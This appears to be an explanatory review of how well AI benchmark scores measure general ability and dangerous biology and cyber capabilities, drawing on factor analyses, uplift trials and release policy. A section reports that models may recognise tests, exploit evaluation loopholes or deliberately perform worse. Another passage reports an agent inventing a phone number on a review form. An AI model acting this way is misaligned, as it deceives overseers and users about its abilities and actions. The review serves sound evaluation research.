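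Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. Eight of the benchmarks had enough models in common to compare. All 28 correlations among them were positive, ranging from .42 to .96 with a mean of .82, but some may be based on as few as five models. For the main factor analysis, Krakauer used the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks in a core set covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One dimension explained 90% of the variance. But the choice of benchmarks matters. The programming benchmark correlated only .04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge that was not among the eight.

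The evidence for the second prediction is much weaker. In an earlier study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to sort benchmarks into CHC's broad abilities but, according to Kearns, could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on one factor shared by every benchmark and another that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. They concluded that the scores were better described as achievement than as intelligence, because they found little sign of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

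Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of human reasoning in which one works out the missing picture in a grid. Under CHC, scores on it should rise with scores on other tests, but they correlated only .09 with models' average on standard benchmarks. Freiesleben's advice to suspect the benchmark first seems right here, because the models generally did worse with images than with text, and low scores may reflect trouble reading the pictures. The researchers also tested only ten models, so the correlation is very uncertain.

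The "fall of G" in Krakauer's title refers to a drop in the share of the variance that one dimension explains, not a drop in models' capability. On the core set, that share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% for models released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers adopting more varied designs and specialising their models.

This is possible, but each figure comes from only seven models. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, their scores bunch together, which tends to weaken correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. Krakauer gives an even lower figure of 64% for the newest models, but this comes from only four models on four benchmarks, too few for a significance test.

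Krakauer also argues that models trade some skills off against others, because the correlations left after removing the general factor are mostly negative, with a mean of −.24. But removing the factor would by itself produce about the same mean. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −.25.

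### Ability, scale or shared training data

Squaring .82 gives about .67, so two benchmarks with that correlation share about 67% of their variance. A general ability would explain this, but so would scale, since larger models trained with more computing power do better at almost everything. Shared training data could also explain it, because developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has learned more from that text will probably do better on history, chemistry and programming questions. All three explanations predict strong positive correlations, so finding such correlations gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the others.

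Release date could also inflate the correlations, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer checked this by removing the linear trend over time from each benchmark's scores. The first dimension then explained 77% of the variance in the core set, down from 90%, and all the correlations stayed positive, so general improvement over time explains only part of them.

Kearns tested the scale explanation on 4,395 openly available models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The scores came from 19 sets of multiple-choice questions in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, on subjects such as logical deduction, sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between scores on two sets was .64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict, the average fell to .48.

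Kearns then fitted several statistical models to the scores. The standard factor model is:

*score = loadings × capabilities + error*

The model treats capabilities as a few hidden quantities. Its loadings measure how much scores on each set of questions depend on each capability, and each set has its own error. One dominant factor explained 72% of the variance that the sets shared.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets capabilities depend on the logarithm of parameter count and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve from the level of random guessing up to a ceiling. With these changes, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that the earlier dominant factor had been a proxy for model size.

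Another of Kearns's results undermines this conclusion. A model with the S-shaped curve but no information about size split the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with size adding very little. Including size improved the model on two indices that balance fit against complexity but slightly worsened most measures of absolute fit.

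Kearns also tested how well the estimated capabilities predicted scores on new tasks. Kearns held out each of the 19 sets in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the highest fifth of scores on the held-out set.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components, which make no allowance for errors specific to one set | 1.473 |
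| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 sets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = .637), and about 70% of it came from a single set. Parameter count alone (bottom row) predicted much worse than either set of capability estimates, so it does not fully account for what the question sets have in common.

Adjusting for model size can also remove real differences in ability. Older children know more words than younger ones, but this does not mean that a vocabulary test measures age. Similarly, larger models may score higher because they are more capable. Size would then be a cause of general ability rather than a rival explanation for the scores, and statistical adjustment could not distinguish between these possibilities.

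### The IntelliBench problem

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented benchmark, "IntelliBench", to show how correlations between benchmarks can mislead. IntelliBench's creators write multiple-choice questions that even experts find hard and announce that the benchmark measures general artificial intelligence. As evidence, they report that models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on theirs.

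The correlation evidence is only as strong as the evidence that the other benchmarks measure intelligence. If they do not, a high correlation with them is evidence that IntelliBench does not measure it either. The benchmarks probably have something meaningful in common, but it could be the computing power used in training, which depends on both model size and the amount of data. Kearns's results do not settle this, because parameter count does not measure the amount of data.

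The evidence for Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test included correlations with sweating palms and other people's ratings, as well as with another questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske turned this approach into a general method in 1959. Researchers measure several traits, each in several ways, and check whether the traits or the methods account for the correlations. IntelliBench would be more convincing as a measure of general intelligence if its scores predicted, for instance, how quickly models learned an unfamiliar job.

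Sühr and colleagues think that a claim about "intelligence" also needs strong correlations with indicators of human intelligence, because readers will take the word in its human sense. Giving models human tests does not automatically provide these correlations. A test might give a model a score even if the model lacks what the test measures in people, just as a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm might show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

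Their formal requirement is measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the trait in the same way in both groups. A simple model of the answer to item *i* is:

*Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ*

Here *ξ* is the person's level of the trait, *λᵢ* is how strongly the item reflects it, *αᵢ* is the item's baseline and *εᵢ* is noise. If *αᵢ* or *λᵢ* differs between people and models, the same score can mean different things.

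Similar scores on personality tests can easily mislead. Many of these tests include reverse-scored items, so agreeing with "I am talkative" and agreeing with "I am quiet" move the score in opposite directions. A model that gives the same answer to every question can therefore score near 3 on a five-point scale. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score would look like an ordinary person's.

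Haznitrama and colleagues found something similar with a test of working memory, in which the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen any needlessly. People scored about .98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, and a little lower when they had to remember them. Models always had the record, but several still scored near zero on the hard picture version. Low scores seem to reflect limits on memory in people and on the use of available information in models.

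Invariance can fail between models too. MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, has 1,763 law questions and only 303 chemistry questions. Extra training in law could raise a model's overall score substantially, but that would not show that the model had become more intelligent in general.

Sühr and colleagues therefore want new constructs based on how models differ. Kearns also warns against adopting CHC wholesale. Freiesleben would still start from CHC and revise it where necessary, because it is a well-developed theory and keeps "reasoning" close to its human meaning.

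Researchers can reasonably use Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory as a hypothesis about AI models as long as they count the evidence against it, including Ilić and Gignac's failure to find its broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give models a total score across CHC's domains, which assumes that the hypothesis is at least roughly right.

### Does the ability have to cause the scores?

All the evidence so far is correlational. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that correlations can never be enough to establish validity. On this causal account, as Freiesleben explains, a test validly measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Among schoolchildren, for instance, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but shoe size does not measure vocabulary,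 however high the correlation.

Even among people, a general factor does not prove that a general ability exists. Krakauer describes two ways that scores on different mental tests could be positively correlated without a single underlying ability. Each test may draw on many small processes, some of which other tests also use, or abilities that start out separate may help one another develop.

Freiesleben replies that the causal account is too demanding for research on language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers. Refusing to speak of capabilities until they find a mechanism for reasoning would be too restrictive, since such terms can be useful for describing and predicting what a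 model does. Checking correlations is still a necessary test, because any causal structure should produce them. Even without such a structure, a good match with the nomological network gives some justification for using the human vocabulary.

This is a reasonable defence of the procedure, but Freiesleben concedes Borsboom's main point, that a match between scores and theory does not establish a cause. A benchmark that passes all four steps measures reasoning only "relative to" the chosen network. Passing would support the claim that models' scores behave as the theory of general intelligence predicts, but not that a general intelligence produces them.

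Experiments could give better evidence about causes, and they are easier to run on models than on people. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can control a model's training data, or give every model the same extra practice on a task before testing. Researchers could also train a model on one kind of problem and see whether it improves on unrelated ones. Because the model's size would stay the same and the new data would contain nothing about the other problems, improvement on all of them would favour a general ability over scale or shared data as the explanation.

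## Testing whether benchmark scores show dangerous capabilities

AI companies test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Cronbach and Meehl held that one validates an inference rather than a test. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane later extended validity to cover decisions, asking for evidence about both the interpretation of a score and its use.

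As Reynolds explains, Messick treated validity as one overall judgment that draws on several kinds of evidence, including the test's content, how people arrive at their answers and the consequences of using the scores. Kane asks anyone who relies on a score to set out each inference that leads from the score to a decision, and to give more evidence for inferences that claim more. Strong evidence for one inference does not make up for weak evidence for another.

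Reynolds adds that inferences may each be well supported without supporting one another. Suppose a benchmark shows that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and a law firm shows that its lawyers catch most errors in memos drafted with AI. Both findings may be right, but the benchmark result is no evidence about the memos, even though both concern "legal work". Vendors of legal-research software made a similar unsupported inference when they cited how they had built their tools to advertise them as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources). A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

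### From a biology score to a risk

In biology, the argument from a benchmark score to a danger has roughly four steps:

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The model answers expert-level biology questions | The score reflects usable knowledge, not memorised answers |
| So it can advise a novice | The model copes with the questions a novice would ask, and the novice can tell good advice from bad |
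| So the novice succeeds in a laboratory | The novice lacked advice rather than practical skill |
| So the risk of an attack rises | Someone who wants to cause harm would get past the model's safeguards and obtain everything else an attack requires |

There is good evidence that models can answer the questions. A post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), by a researcher on a laboratory trial described below, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The later steps are about people, so testing them means measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources alone. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, this tests predictive validity, because success in a laboratory was not used to calculate the benchmark score.

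Two studies from February 2026 measured uplift at different steps in the argument from benchmark scores to dangerous capabilities. Novices answered questions at a computer in one study and worked in a laboratory in the other. Both studies used models available in mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, did longer computing tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

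Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.4 times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. They rose from about 5/95 to 17/83, which is about 3.9 times as high (rounding explains the difference from 4.16). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both studies, repeats the "4.16 times more accurate" wording.

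Novices scored much higher on the Virology Capabilities Test with AI, averaging 0.277 compared with 0.051 without it. Experts without AI averaged 0.222, but this comparison overstates the novices' advantage because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time.

The results also show that a model's score when working alone is a poor guide to how well novices will do with its help. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 0.492 and novices using models scored 0.253, even though the novices only had to pass on a correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211, but a few participants had come across questions from that exam online.

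On Long-Form Virology, a design problem, AI produced no gain. People without AI scored 0.582 and people with AI scored 0.534, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given all the participants the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed much of the advantage of having AI, since nobody had to search for it. They also accidentally left a required part of the instructions out of the participants' version, and the models sometimes refused to help. These problems make the result hard to interpret, but uplift does depend on what the comparison group has. A model that saves people a long search will show less uplift if the researchers have already done the searching.

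### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help leads to practical success. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on basic tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They turned off the models' safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

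Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about three times in four.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

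The researchers also pooled results from all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore lower the success rate somewhat or more than double it, although they estimated an 85.5% probability that it helps. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it summarizes the evidence better than "no effect" does.

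### Reading the two studies together

For eight weeks, 77 novices had access to models that had outscored most virologists on a benchmark, but only four novices completed the core sequence. With mid-2025 models, benchmark success did not fully carry over to laboratory success.

"Artificial intelligence and biosecurity" suggests that uplift itself may have been smaller in the laboratory, but this is less certain. The best estimates are a 3.4-fold gain at the computer and a 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory, but the two intervals overlap. The computer study's interval starts at an odds ratio of 2.63, or about a 2.4-fold gain in accuracy, while the laboratory interval extends to 2.62-fold. The two studies also used different people and tasks.

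Biology benchmarks could still be good measures of knowledge despite both studies' results, because knowledge may not be enough to succeed in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap: experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models badly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models could have helped them interpret what they saw. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some of what they needed was easier to learn by watching.

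Bad advice seems to have mattered too. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at a decision participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with getting it right, but only 12 of them completed the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. However, some of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage might therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

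This matters for newer models because better advice can fix a bad plan but may not make up for poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and coped better with poorly written questions, and they think future trials could find more uplift. Their finding is about the quality of the advice, so it does not show how many novices would succeed with a 2026 model. But it is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as a lasting limit on how much AI can help novices.

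Even a large effect in a laboratory would not by itself establish real-world risk. The trial provided an equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find. The attacker might also have to get past a model's safeguards, and *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models with similar hazardous knowledge differ markedly in how well they resist attempts to extract it. But safeguards may be weak in practice, since 89.6% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting around them.

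Nobody can run a trial of this last step, so people rely on judgment. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A fivefold uplift is well above the top of the 2025 trial's interval. The forecast is also only an informed guess, and experts and forecasters had substantially overestimated how many novices would succeed in that trial.

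### Finding software flaws and exploiting them

A phrase such as "cyber capabilities" can cover more than one construct. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was a leap forward in both finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each claim separately.

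The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of this skill, into an index on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Some people had thought it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because of results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because of benchmarks that were too easy to separate the two models. When two models score near the maximum, a tie is little evidence that they are equally capable.

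Many of these benchmarks give the model a description of the flaw. An attacker without that description has to find a flaw first, so a high score does not show that the model can carry out a whole attack. Reynolds's warning about disconnected inferences applies directly here.

Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws that was hard enough to be informative, so it looked at real-world results. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect higher spending as well as a more capable model. Spending on the search rose sharply, with Anthropic committing up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

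The software library curl allows a fairer comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Since curl is only one project and unusually well checked, this result does not establish how much the model would find elsewhere. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that its practical advantage over earlier models was unclear and might come mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

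The number of flaws a model finds in real code is closer to what people care about than a benchmark score, but it also depends on the money and effort spent finding them, so it is not necessarily better evidence of the model's ability. A more direct test would give an older and a newer model the same budget and the same unexamined code.

### When a model recognises a test

These inferences all assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

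Cronbach and Meehl raised a similar problem with personality tests whose scores shift when the instructions change. A model that recognises that it is being tested may act as if it had different instructions from those the tester gave it. It might refuse a request that it would fulfil for an ordinary user, or perform worse than it could.

The comparison has a limit, because personality tests measure typical behaviour and capability tests measure what a model can do. People can make themselves look more agreeable than they are, but wanting to impress doesn't let them solve problems beyond their ability. If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, it can do the task, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A low score is ambiguous, because the model might lack the ability or might have changed its behaviour for the test. This complicates release decisions, because a company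 would use a low score to argue that a model is safe.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. Investigators can check by deliberately doing what Cronbach and Meehl described. They can vary the cues that suggest a test while keeping the task the same, and see whether the results change. If the results change, investigators should interpret the original score more narrowly.

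### Using imperfect scores to decide

People who run these tests know the tests are imperfect, and can reply that a decision about release doesn't require proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. "We cannot rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "the model would help", and on Kane's account it needs less support. A company can make the weaker claim without establishing every step from a benchmark to an attack, as long as it lacks good evidence that one of the steps fails.

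Adding safeguards on the basis of a rough test can be reasonable when missing a danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. If a harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the burden of the safeguards that would prevent it, the safeguards are worth adding when the chance of that harm is above 1 in 1,000. In practice nobody knows the ratio, and false alarms have drawbacks, such as models refusing to answer legitimate scientific questions. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm.

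A benchmark also can't help a company tell which new models need stronger safeguards if it flags all of them. The METR post explains that companies could once use biology benchmarks to help rule out risk, because models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. Because scores on different benchmarks share a general factor, a strong new model will probably do well on the biology ones too.

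Tests in more realistic settings can supply some of the missing information. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose giving models a few long, messy tasks in the real world and studying their behavior closely. In their first experiment, they asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review form, which a test of programming skill alone would not have revealed.

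Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can understate ability as well as overstate it. An agent may fail a benchmark task because of an obstacle that has little to do with the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (a check that a user is human). In a test where a person watches a single run, that person can remove the obstacle. A single success in such a test shows that something is possible, which is useful as an early warning, but it doesn't show how often it would happen. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want these tests to supplement benchmarks rather than replace them.

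Laboratory trials better estimate how much a model typically helps, but they are slow. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running. The METR post proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks, which companies would still run on every model. If models with a certain benchmark score repeatedly provided little uplift in trials, a similar score for a new model would be more reassuring than it is now.

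A trial can also underestimate the danger, because determined users may become more skilled with a model than the participants did, and other people may build tools that make it more useful. The METR post therefore recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. According to the post, the evidence can come somewhat after release only if the company can still tighten the model's safeguards and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. A developer cannot take back copies of a model that people have downloaded, so the evidence for downloadable models has to come before release.
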